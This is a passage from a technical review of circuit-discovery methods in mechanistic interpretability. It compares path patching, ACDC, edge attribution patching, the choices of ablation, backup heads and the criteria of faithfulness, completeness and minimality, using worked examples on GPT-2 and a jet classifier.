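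Merullo and colleagues also tested how the late heads respond when the middle heads change. Some middle heads suppress wrong answers in the "Mary and John" task, but on the colour task they spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. When the researchers forced four of these heads to attend only to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the late copying heads attended less to the wrong colours. This is better evidence for a link than a high patching score, because the researchers had correctly predicted how the receiving heads would respond.

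The search is greedy, meaning it finalizes each stage before starting the next. It may miss a head that acts on the output through ten weak intermediaries, because each one falls below the cut-off and the search never traces their inputs.

### What to use as the corrupted input

A patching result is about the difference between two particular inputs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that the choice of inputs largely defines the task. If the corrupted sentence replaces one name with a random one, the experiment measures how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it prefers Mary to John.

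Corrupted values can come from another ordinary input (resampling), from rearranging pieces or whole examples so that they no longer match the original label (permuting), or from adding random noise. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also list setting the input to its average or to zero. Rai and Ganguly tried resampled particles, permuted jets and Gaussian noise, and found that noise did not work with the recovery score.

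Resampling gives every component only values that it actually produces on some input, while noise can give it values that it never produces. Suppose that C only received values of $a$ between 0 and 1 during training. Training didn't determine what C should do at $a = -5$, so a large effect there may be irrelevant to how C normally behaves. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that a search using zeros or averages may select components that compensate for the strange input instead of those the model ordinarily uses.

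Patching with natural inputs can also mislead. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri corrupted the "Mary and John" sentences in three ways and patched GPT-2 small at each layer and word. The largest effect was about 3.2, 5.5 or 1.3 logits, depending on the corruption. Two of the corruptions differed so much in wording that a classifier could tell them apart perfectly from the text alone. A difference between two patching maps may therefore only reflect how often a name occurs, and resampled jets carry the same risk.

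The recovery score is also sensitive to small disturbances when the gap between the clean and corrupted results is small, because it divides by that gap. In the three-head model the gap is 2.2, so a disturbance of 0.05 in the patched score shifts the recovery by only 0.02. If the corrupted input had $a = 0.95$, the gap would be 0.11 and the same disturbance would shift the recovery by 0.45. Rai and Ganguly's gap was −0.068, so their highest recovery score, +4.25, corresponds to a fall of only about 0.29 in the logit difference. When the gap is small, it is safer to report the raw change in the patched score.

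The gap between the clean and corrupted scores can also be too large. If a study scores the model by its loss, and the model is usually right and confident, a corrupted input produces a very large loss. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that even a poor hypothesis then recovers nearly 100% of the gap. They suggest using the loss from a uniform guess as the baseline instead.

### Searching every connection

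The backward search needs a researcher to choose the survivors at each stage. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated it as ACDC, short for Automated Circuit Discovery, which works on the arrows of the graph (its edges) instead of the heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describe the procedure, which comes down to this:

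1. Run the full model on the clean and corrupted inputs. Store its clean output probabilities and every component's corrupted output.
2. Start with all edges in place, and visit them in order from the output backwards.
3. At each edge, give the receiving component the sender's corrupted value through that edge only.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from the full model's, usually by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate.
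5. If the increase is below a threshold set beforehand, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it. Go on to the next edge, leaving the removed ones corrupted.

The three-head model has five edges. We remove an edge if doing so lowers the score by less than a threshold of 0.3. Removing the edge from A to the score lowers the score by 0.2, so we remove it. Removing the edge from C to the score would lower the score by 2, and removing any one of the other three would lower it by 1, so we keep these four. They give a score of 2.0, or 91% of the original.

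With a threshold of 1.1, the procedure still removes the edge from A to the score. It also removes the edge from B to C, because doing so lowers the score by only 1. Removing the edge from A to C then lowers the score by another 1, so the procedure removes that edge too, and the score falls to zero. Each removal passes the test, but together they leave a circuit that does nothing, because the threshold limits the damage at each step and not in total. The finished circuit therefore needs a separate check.

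ACDC became known for reproducing circuits that people had found by hand. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), it selected 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small for a task in which the model fills in a later year in a sentence about a war. Those edges covered all five types of component in the manual circuit.

However, the result depends on the order of the search, because ACDC tests each edge after removing others. If C could get the same signal from either of two relays, ACDC would discard whichever it tried first and then have to keep the other. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that changing the order did change the circuit, and notes that there is no reason to treat the numbering of heads within a layer as meaningful. An ACDC circuit may therefore leave out an edge that the model normally uses.

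### Gradients in place of runs

Testing thousands of edges one at a time is slow. In edge attribution patching, or EAP, a gradient replaces the separate runs. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, write the estimate for an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$g(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{corrupted}} - z_u^{\text{clean}})^\top\, \nabla_v M$$

where $z_u$ is the sender's output, $M$ is the measure of interest, such as the logit difference, and $\nabla_v M$ is its gradient with respect to the receiver's input. One clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass supply the numbers for every edge at once.

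In the three-head model, EAP is exact because everything is linear. The gradient of the score with respect to C's input from A is 1, and $a$ changes by −1, so the estimated change in the score is −1, which matches the true change from corrupting that edge.

EAP's linear approximation can fail at a softmax. Suppose a late head gives three particles scores of 6, 0 and 0, and an early head contributes the whole 6. The first particle gets a weight of 0.995. Removing the early head's signal would lower that weight to 0.333, a fall of 0.66. But the softmax is almost flat at 6, so the gradient there gives an estimated fall of only 0.03, and EAP would rank this link near the bottom.

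EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) reduces the error by averaging gradients from several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the softmax example, averaging the slopes at scores of 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6 gives a predicted fall of 0.52, which is much closer to the actual fall.

Haklay and colleagues identify a further problem with adding up an edge's scores over all positions. If an edge has large scores with opposite signs at two positions, they can cancel to nearly zero. When they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small for the "Mary and John" task with and without this cancellation, 17% of the top 1% of edges differed, compared with only 4% between different data samples ranked by a single method. They therefore score each position separately, grouping words by role when sentences vary in length. This solution can't be applied to jets, because their particles have no fixed roles.

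### How the searches compare

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that EAP's estimates explained only about 27% of the variation in exact patching effects on one task, yet EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC did. The paper attributes this to the fact that a circuit depends on the ranking of the edges, which can be roughly right even when the estimated effect sizes are wrong.

Mueller and colleagues made the broadest comparison, though their results don't include ACDC. For each method, they built circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and measured how far each circuit's logit difference was from the full model's. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, to check directly whether each method ranked the true edges above the others. The middle columns below give the distance on the "Mary and John" task, where 0 is best. The last column gives an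 AUC for the known circuit.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, edge by edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Across all the tasks and models Mueller and colleagues tested, EAP-IG with averaging over inputs did best. Exact patching, which EAP approximates, did surprisingly badly in two of the three columns. They suggest that one reason is that its computational demands limited them to fewer examples. They also note that exact patching tests each edge with all the others intact, and the effect of removing hundreds of edges together isn't the sum of those separate effects. EAP shares the second weakness, so that weakness alone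 can't explain why EAP did better than exact patching.

The learned mask in the last row belongs to a different family of methods, which put an adjustable gate on every edge and train all the gates together, rewarding a circuit that behaves like the full model and penalising the number of open gates. Haider and colleagues compared the best known of these, Edge Pruning, with EAP on GPT-2. On the year task, both kept about 97% accuracy, but Edge Pruning removed 75% of the heads and EAP removed 22%. On the "Mary and John" task, the Edge Pruning circuit scored 95% and the EAP circuit 0%. The 0% is hard to reconcile with EAP's near-perfect 0.03 on the same task in Mueller and colleagues' comparison, so the details of the setup evidently affect the results a lot, and a single table is not enough to choose a method.

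The older methods are all still in use. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trained a graph neural network to pick out circuit edges, but ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG all recovered more of the true edges than it did when the circuits had to be no larger than the real one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) changes only how EAP and EAP-IG compute their gradients. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), from October, compares ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a gate-training method, giving each the same 100 prompts and at most 30 minutes. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, includes several families of methods so that users can check a circuit from one method against another. In a model with 96 arrows between heads, it is practical to test every arrow exactly, so computing time is hardly a reason to approximate.

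### Whole chains

Even exact tests of single edges can give the wrong picture of a chain. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes, preemption and non-transitivity. In preemption, a backup takes over when the researcher removes the edge that normally carries the signal, so the edge appears idle. In non-transitivity, A affects B and B affects C, but nothing from A reaches C through B. For example, B might write two numbers, one that depends on A and one that doesn't, while C reads only the second. Patching A changes B and patching B changes C, so each edge shows an effect when tested separately, even though A's signal stops at B.

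The direct way to fix the second problem is to patch the chain as a unit, inserting A's clean value only into B's input and B's recomputed output only into C's input, as in the fifth row of the table for the three-head model. But the number of possible chains grows quickly with model size. If a chain can use at most one head in each layer, the jet model's sixteen heads form 624 chains, few enough to test exhaustively, while the heads in GPT-2 small form about 23 trillion.

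Chen and colleagues run ACDC many times instead of testing every chain. They first rewrite each layer as a sum of separate terms, including extra terms to account for the feed-forward block's nonlinear response to combined inputs. ACDC then produces one circuit for every ten text samples. They repeat this for two altered versions of each text that do not involve the skill under study, such as continuing a repeated passage. They count a chain as part of the skill if it appears often in the circuits for the original texts and is absent from those for the altered ones.

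The removal tests come from an earlier version of the work, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which used a simpler greedy search. Removing the few hundred chains for a skill left the model's original prediction intact in at most 8% of samples, compared with 18 to 30% after removing 500 random chains. The gap is not large because removing random chains was already destructive. Removing the chains for any one skill also ruined the predictions for all the others. This fits the claim in both versions that complex skills contain simpler ones, but it makes the test a poor guide to whether a chain belongs to a specific skill.

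### A greedy search on a known formula

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) used a backward search to check a specific idea about how a model works. They trained ten-layer transformers to convert numbers between bases. The model receives a number, a base and a digit position, and must output the digit at that position. For 255 in base 16, the digit at position 0 is 15. The textbook method raises the base to the power of the position, divides the number by that power, rounds down, and takes the remainder after dividing by the base.

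The model appears to represent the intermediate results. A linear readout of its vector at the digit-position token could predict the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. One natural interpretation is that the model computes the quotient at that token and sends it to the output.

To find out what the two output positions receive, Darade and Thorat searched for important routes between token positions, rather than between individual heads. Starting from the output positions, they blocked attention to one earlier position at a time, first in the lowest layer, then in the lowest two, and so on. They kept a route if the first drop in accuracy exceeded 2 percentage points and extending the block caused further drops of more than a fifth of that size. They stopped extending after two failures in a row. The earlier position on each kept route then became a new destination, and they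 repeated the search from there.

The full networks answered 99.83% of held-out questions correctly, averaged over three training runs. With only the kept routes open, the average fell to 93.40%, so errors rose from about one question in 600 to one in 15. Some of the routes that the search discarded evidently contributed to accuracy. The kept routes made up 28% of the possible position-to-position relations and 20% of the connections when counted layer by layer. The three networks shared 17 of the 18 relations that appeared in any of them, and most of these remained under different thresholds.

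In the resulting circuit, the number, the base and the digit position travel to the output by mostly separate routes and are combined only there, which contradicts the idea that the network computes a quotient early and passes it along. Darade and Thorat then used patching to test the route from the digit-position token. They replaced that token's keys and values with those from a second question, but only where the output positions read them, and left the token's own vector unchanged. When the second question had a different number or a different base, every answer stayed the same. When it had a different digit position, 99.84% of the answers switched to those of the second question.

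The quotient can be read at the token, but the output positions take only the digit position from it. Similarly, even if a researcher can predict the class from an early attention head's output, a late head may be using some other part of that output. Darade and Thorat claim only that the routes they kept are sufficient for most of the task, not that this set is minimal or the only one.

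## What removing a head measures

Path patching can show that a late head uses an early head's signal. To find out how much the classification depends on either head, researchers usually switch it off, or ablate it, and measure how much worse the model performs. The later layers still need some value in place of the head's output, so every ablation replaces that output with something else. Four replacements are common, and they can give very different results for the same head.

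### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, which removes its entire contribution to the residual stream. But a head may add nearly the same vector on every input, and later layers may depend on that vector even though it carries no information about the class.

Suppose an early head writes $a = 10$ for every jet. Other heads add evidence $e$, which is +1 for top jets and −1 for QCD jets. A unit in a late feed-forward block reads the total, subtracts 9, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

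$$u = \max(0,\; a + e - 9)$$

The unit outputs 2 for a top jet and 0 for a QCD jet, so it separates the classes perfectly, with an AUC of 1. If we set $a$ to 0, the results before the cut-off are −8 and −10, so the unit outputs 0 for both and the AUC falls to 0.5. Zero ablation makes the head look essential for telling the classes apart, although the head outputs 10 for both. Replacing that output with its average, or with its value on another jet, would change nothing.

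Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps for this reason, and instead used mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes only the variation, so the test measures what the head's response to the particular input contributes.

Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the reference set. Every "Mary and John" sentence repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still carry the information that there is a duplicate. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. The reference set also matters for a classifier. If a head writes +1 for top jets and −1 for QCD jets, its average over top jets is +1, and replacing its output with that value has no effect on top jets. Its average over a sample with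 99 QCD jets for every top jet is −0.98, which gives top jets almost the full QCD signal. A balanced sample gives an average of 0, which favors neither class but is a value this head never outputs.

Wang and colleagues also took a separate average for each position in each sentence template, to preserve grammatical information. Particles have no fixed roles, so a jet study must also average over particles, which removes the differences between them. The meaning of "mean ablation" also varies. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses it for making a head attend equally to its own position and all earlier ones, so the head still moves information about the input.

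Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input, chosen at random. The head does produce such values, but they may contradict everything else in the stream. Suppose the class score is the sum of two heads' outputs, and each head writes +1 for top jets and −1 for QCD jets. Replacing one head's output with its mean over a balanced set leaves scores of 1 for top jets and −1 for QCD jets, so the AUC is still 1. Resampling from a balanced set gives top jets a score of 2 or 0 and QCD jets 0 or −2, and the AUC falls to 0.875. Both replacements remove everything the head conveyed about the jet, but resampling also inserts the wrong class's value half the time.

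Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. For an input $x$ and a matched input $x'$ of the other class, they convert a replacement value $v$ into a dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the two original outputs. A dose of 1 leaves the output unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 inserts the other class's value. Suppose a head writes 10.1 for a top jet and 9.9 for a matched QCD jet. For the top jet, a replacement value of 10 gives a dose of 0, but a value of zero gives −100, which is a hundred times as far past neutral as the real QCD jet. The researcher has not chosen this dose. It depends on how large the head's constant output is compared with its difference between classes.

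### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement does damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or put it in a state that never arose in training. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed. To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the output with the constant that does the least harm:

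$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(X),\, M(X)\big)$$

$M(X)$ is the full model's prediction for input $X$, $M_a(X)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between them. There is no formula for $a^*$, so gradient descent approximates it, starting from the mean.

No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower expected loss than $a^*$. A constant such as zero or the mean can at best tie with it. Resampling draws a random value independently of the input, so its expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses.

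Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, using the "Mary and John" task. They also included counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matched sentence with random names. This method disturbs the rest of the sentence very little, but it needs matched inputs, which are hard to make for jets.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median) |
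|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, zero ablation did nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, and mean ablation did three times as much. Optimal ablation has a lower loss than zero, mean or resample ablation by definition, so the last column shows how much the choice of method matters but not which method is right. The correlations are better evidence for optimal ablation, because its definition doesn't guarantee that it will rank components more like counterfactual ablation than the other methods do.

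The choice of replacement affects whole circuits too. For circuits of 1,000 edges in the same task, replacing everything outside the circuit with optimal constants gave a loss 62% lower than using means and 88% lower than using resampled values. Whether a set of heads passes a sufficiency test can therefore depend on the replacement used.

A large loss under optimal ablation is strong evidence that the model depends on the head, because replacing the head's output with a different constant would not have prevented the loss, provided gradient descent came close to the best constant. But the loss measures distance from the full model's predictions, so it also rises when removing a head improves the predictions. Another measure is needed to tell whether removing the head made the predictions better or worse.

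### What to report for a classifier

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested three language models with about a billion active parameters each. One task used sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. All three models did so 99.6% of the time. In each model, Xu picked the five heads that attended most selectively from the end of the sentence to the last two digits of the first year, and mean-ablated them together.

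In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell by 68.6 percentage points. In OLMo 1B, it fell by only 0.6 points, but the logit difference between valid and invalid completions fell by 1.98, from about 5.0. The OLMo heads had contributed a good part of this difference, but the remainder was enough to keep valid completions ahead, so accuracy alone would not reveal the heads' contribution.

The logit difference can mislead in the other direction if a study averages it over only one class. Suppose a classifier's average logit difference is 3 for top jets and −3 for QCD jets. Removing one head changes these averages to 2 and −4, and removing another changes them to 2 and −2. Both removals lower the top-jet average by 1, but only the second head helped to separate the classes.

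A classifier study should therefore report the AUC, or the accuracy at the threshold it uses, along with the change in logit difference for each class. Ahmad and colleagues apply a similar rule to language models that judge whether statements are true, counting a component as part of the core only if it supports the right answer on both true and false statements.

Removing a head can also raise accuracy. Another of Xu's tasks gave the model two people's cities and asked for one of them. Removing the five heads that a similar screen picked out in Pythia raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of any text, and Xu argues that their output was competing with the computation that finds the city. Removing any one of the five alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. Those single gains add up to at least 65 points, more than the 37.4 points gained by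 removing all five together, although Xu describes a group's effect as roughly the sum of the single effects.

Xu's exact figures may be unreliable. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time on the "Mary and John" task, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. Both used sentences of the same general form, so differences in names and templates seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

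### When later heads compensate

Removing a head that the model uses may reduce performance only slightly, because later heads receive changed input and can compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed all three of the main heads that copy the right name to the output in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the altered model and found that eight other heads, now known as backup heads, had taken over the copying. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like the main heads. The other four did not, and two of them copied both names equally. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, may have encouraged this redundancy, but they did not test this.

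Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much backup heads take over when the main heads are removed. On their sentences, removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise was limiting the drop in logit difference, they removed the main heads again but froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57. The same test could be used on any early head that seems unimportant, by removing it, freezing the later heads one at a time, and seeing whether the loss grows.

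Backup heads are hard to identify before the main heads are removed. Gong and colleagues ranked all the candidate heads by several measures of the intact model, and the best measure separated the eight backups from the rest with an AUC of only 0.665. Ranking the heads by how much their own ablation effects grew once the main heads were gone raised the AUC to 0.941.

Some apparent compensation comes from normalisation rather than from other heads. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4) and normalisation divides it by its length, 5, so the second entry becomes 0.8. If we remove a head that supplied the 3, the length drops to 4 and the second entry becomes 1.0, although nothing else in the model has changed its output. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough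 because they measured it only on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest and clipped each value to the range 0 to 100%.

Rescaling does not explain the GPT-2 backups, though. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth and stood out even more clearly from the other heads. In the Particle Transformer, which normalises each layer's heads jointly, removing one head can also strengthen or weaken the other three in its layer before any later head reads their output.

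Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues disagree, arguing that the compensating components were already responding to the signal before anyone removed it. Head D in the earlier four-head example, which subtracts $0.5a$ from the score, works this way. A's signal adds 2.2 to the score through the other routes, but removing head A lowers the score by only 1.7 because D then has nothing to subtract. D therefore seems to repair 0.5 of the damage.

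To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues used four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a true-or-false task. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. They changed the signal in these neurons step by step and measured the contribution $E$ of other components at each dose. If a component only switched on after a failure, $E$ would stay flat and then rise. They found that a straight line fitted better:

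$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons. A negative $\gamma$ means the component's contribution rises as the core signal fades. Of the 81 components the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads on the "Mary and John" task followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

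This fits another of Gong and colleagues' findings, that the backups responded more strongly as they removed more of the main heads. But the evidence comes mostly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth or falsehood, so the proportion of negative slopes may differ for other tasks and components. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a compensating head belongs in the circuit because it is part of the model's computation even when no heads have been removed.

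A head's importance can also depend on which other heads are active. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every head in several Llama 3 models a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They trained all the gates together, ten times per task from different random starting points. Across the tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run. But on the syntax task, no more than 1.5% of heads in any model helped in all ten runs. Results were more stable for mathematics, where 18 to 38% of heads helped in every run. Some of the variation may come from how the gates were trained, but Nam and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task.

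### Controls

Removing any five heads may hurt a model, so the loss from removing a chosen set means little without a comparison. Xu compared each chosen set with ten random sets of the same size, drawn from the other heads in the same layers. Removing the five chosen Pythia heads lowered the score on the year task by 68.6 points, while removing the random sets did not lower it.

The comparison is less useful for early layers. In a task where the model continues a series such as the days of the week, all five heads Xu chose in OLMo were in the first layer, and ablating them cut accuracy by 80.5 points. Ablating random sets from that layer cut it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1, so the chosen set was only 1.3 standard deviations worse than the random average. A single random draw had cut accuracy by 40.7 points, which made the chosen heads look much more special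 than they were.

This is a particular problem for a claimed link that starts in the first layer. If that layer has four heads, each head can be compared with only three others, and removing it would do the most damage one time in four by chance.

Gong and colleagues used a stricter control to check that the backups respond to the loss of the main heads and not to damage in general. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, in the damage their removal caused, and in how much it changed the model's output. Removing these sets instead of the main heads identified the backups with an AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

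A result also needs a confidence interval, which should reflect the uncertainty that matters for the claim. For a change in AUC, a researcher can resample the test jets with replacement, compute the AUC with and without the head on that same sample, and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. It captures uncertainty from the choice of test jets, but not from the choice of random heads or the training of the model. Xu, for instance, used only one trained copy of each model and notes that, in an earlier experiment with a small model, retraining changed which heads did the copying.

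An interval can also show that an effect is real but small. Gong and colleagues used twelve cases from four kinds of circuit to test whether their ranking predicts how much each head compensates. The average rank correlation was 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. The interval excludes zero, but the correlation is too low to reliably predict how much any individual head compensates.

Finally, researchers should test heads on different data from the data they used to choose them. Suppose none of a model's sixteen heads has any effect, and each measured drop in AUC is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest of the sixteen drops will average about 0.018, but the same head's drop on fresh jets will average zero. Gong and colleagues avoided this error in the twelve-case test by ranking the heads on one set of prompts and measuring compensation on another. Optimal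 ablation needs the same precaution because it fits its constants to data. When Li and Janson used it to locate stored facts in a language model, they trained the constants on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the other 40%.

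## Leave-one-out tests and the meaning of minimal

Removing a head from an otherwise intact model shows whether the model can do without it. To see whether a circuit can do without it, the researcher has to switch off every head outside the circuit and then remove the head from what remains. This is a leave-one-out test. For a circuit $C$ and a performance measure $F$, such as the average logit difference or the AUC, the loss for a head $v$ is

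$$\text{loss}_C(v) = F(C) - F(C \setminus \{v\})$$

Here $F(C)$ is the performance when only the heads in $C$ are working, and $C \setminus \{v\}$ is the same circuit without $v$. Replacing $C$ with the whole model $M$ gives $F(M) - F(M \setminus \{v\})$, the difference an ordinary ablation measures.

The two losses can be completely different. Suppose an early head A writes a signal and a late head X turns it into evidence for the class. A backup head B can do the same as X, but only does so when X is inactive. A researcher has found the circuit {A, X}. Removing X from the whole model causes no loss, because B takes over. But removing it from the circuit destroys the behaviour, because B is outside the circuit and already off.

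A head can also be necessary in the full model but not in the circuit. Suppose a head outside the circuit adds noise to the class score, and a head W inside the circuit reads that noise and cancels it. When the circuit runs alone, the noisy head is switched off, so W has nothing to cancel.

### One early head and two late ones

Take a circuit with an early head A and two late heads, X and Y, that both read A's signal. Let the performance be 1 if the circuit classifies correctly and 0 if it is at chance. The late heads could combine in at least two ways:

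| A | X | Y | Both late heads needed | Either late head enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 1 | 1 |
| off | on | on | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | on | 0 | 1 |
| on | on | off | 0 | 1 |
| on | off | off | 0 | 0 |
| off | off | on | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | off | 0 | 0 |
| off | off | off | 0 | 0 |

A leave-one-out test compares the first row with the next three. If the circuit needs both late heads, the test finds all three heads. If either late head is enough, the test finds only A, because removing X or Y alone causes zero loss. Discarding both X and Y would then leave the circuit in the fifth row, which does nothing.

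Removing the late heads X and Y together, as well as one at a time, shows how they combine. If either head is enough, the joint loss is 1 and the single losses add up to 0. If both are needed, the joint loss is still 1, but the single losses add up to 2. If the heads add separate amounts to the logit difference, the joint loss equals the sum of the single losses. A joint loss larger than the sum therefore suggests that the heads can replace each other, although heads that merely add can produce the same pattern when the measure has a ceiling, as accuracy does.

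Another option is a keep-only-one test, which keeps one late head and removes the other, with A still on. Its results are the opposite of those from leave-one-out. It finds both late heads when either is enough and neither when both are needed, so the two tests are most useful as a pair. Rai and Ganguly use another variant for the jet circuit, in which they add a single head.

The circuit might also have a late head Z that suppresses the answer. If X and Y each add 1 to the logit difference and Z subtracts 0.5, the circuit scores 1.5. Removing Z raises the score to 2, so the loss from removing it is −0.5. A researcher who keeps only heads with a positive loss will drop Z, and the remaining circuit will do the task better than the model. That circuit is fine for someone who wants a small classifier, but it is a worse description of how the model works.

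The "Mary and John" circuit includes two suppressors, heads that lower the model's scores for the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, so that its mistakes are penalised less heavily. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives better evidence that suppressors can be useful. It examines how Qwen3-4B, a language model, labels a sentence after seeing a dozen labelled examples in its prompt. Removing 24 suppressing heads together nearly tripled the model's average margin for the right label. But the model then favoured whichever label had come last in the prompt, a bias that these heads normally counteract. The average margin did not reflect this bias, so a leave-one-out test based on it would have made the heads look purely harmful.

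### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. The circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the full model, meaning that this difference is small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

It is complete if the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage. For every set of heads $K$ taken from the circuit, removing $K$ from both should leave them with similar performance:

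$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

The circuit {A, X} from the backup example is faithful but fails this test. With $K$ = {X}, the circuit scores 0, while the model scores 1 because it still has the backup head, B. A complete circuit has to include B.

Finally, the circuit is minimal if every head in it makes a difference in some situation:

$$\text{for every } v \in C \text{ there is a } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\} \text{ with a large } |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

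The minimality test lets the researcher remove a set $K$ of other heads before removing the head being tested. When $K$ is empty, this is a leave-one-out test. If either of two late heads, X and Y, is enough on its own, removing only Y causes no loss in performance. Y still passes the minimality test with $K$ = {X}, because removing Y after X takes performance from 1 to 0.

This makes "minimal" a weaker word than it sounds. Wang and colleagues illustrate their criteria with a model that runs two separate sub-circuits side by side and succeeds if either one works. Suppose one of these has two heads and the other has three, with every head in a sub-circuit needed for that sub-circuit to work:

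| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal (Wang and colleagues) | Irreducible | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two-head sub-circuit | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The three-head sub-circuit | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| All five heads | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| All five and an idle head | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Wang and colleagues would want the five-head circuit, because the model uses both parts. But removing any single head doesn't reduce performance, so the circuit fails a leave-one-out test at every head.

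Completeness is hard to check because it must hold for every possible $K$. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and Wang and colleagues had even more to consider because they count each head separately at each word position, so they tested only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads gave small differences between circuit and model. A greedy search, which added to $K$ whatever increased the difference most, found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own criterion. The sets found by the greedy search mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what these sets had in common.

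They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and suppressor heads. Its performance was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the complete circuit's differed by 0.46, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the simpler one. Its incompleteness showed only when they removed groups of heads from both the circuit and the model, and the model kept much more of its performance. Under the greedy search, though, both circuits did about equally badly.

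The minimality test required a suitable set $K$ for each head. Removing the other heads in the same group was usually enough, but some heads needed a more careful choice. With $K$ removed, removing the head itself changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in every case. This is a low threshold, and a researcher who tries enough sets may find a 1% effect for almost any head. The result makes it unlikely that the circuit contains completely idle heads, but it does not show that the task needs all 26.

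### Irreducible and smallest circuits

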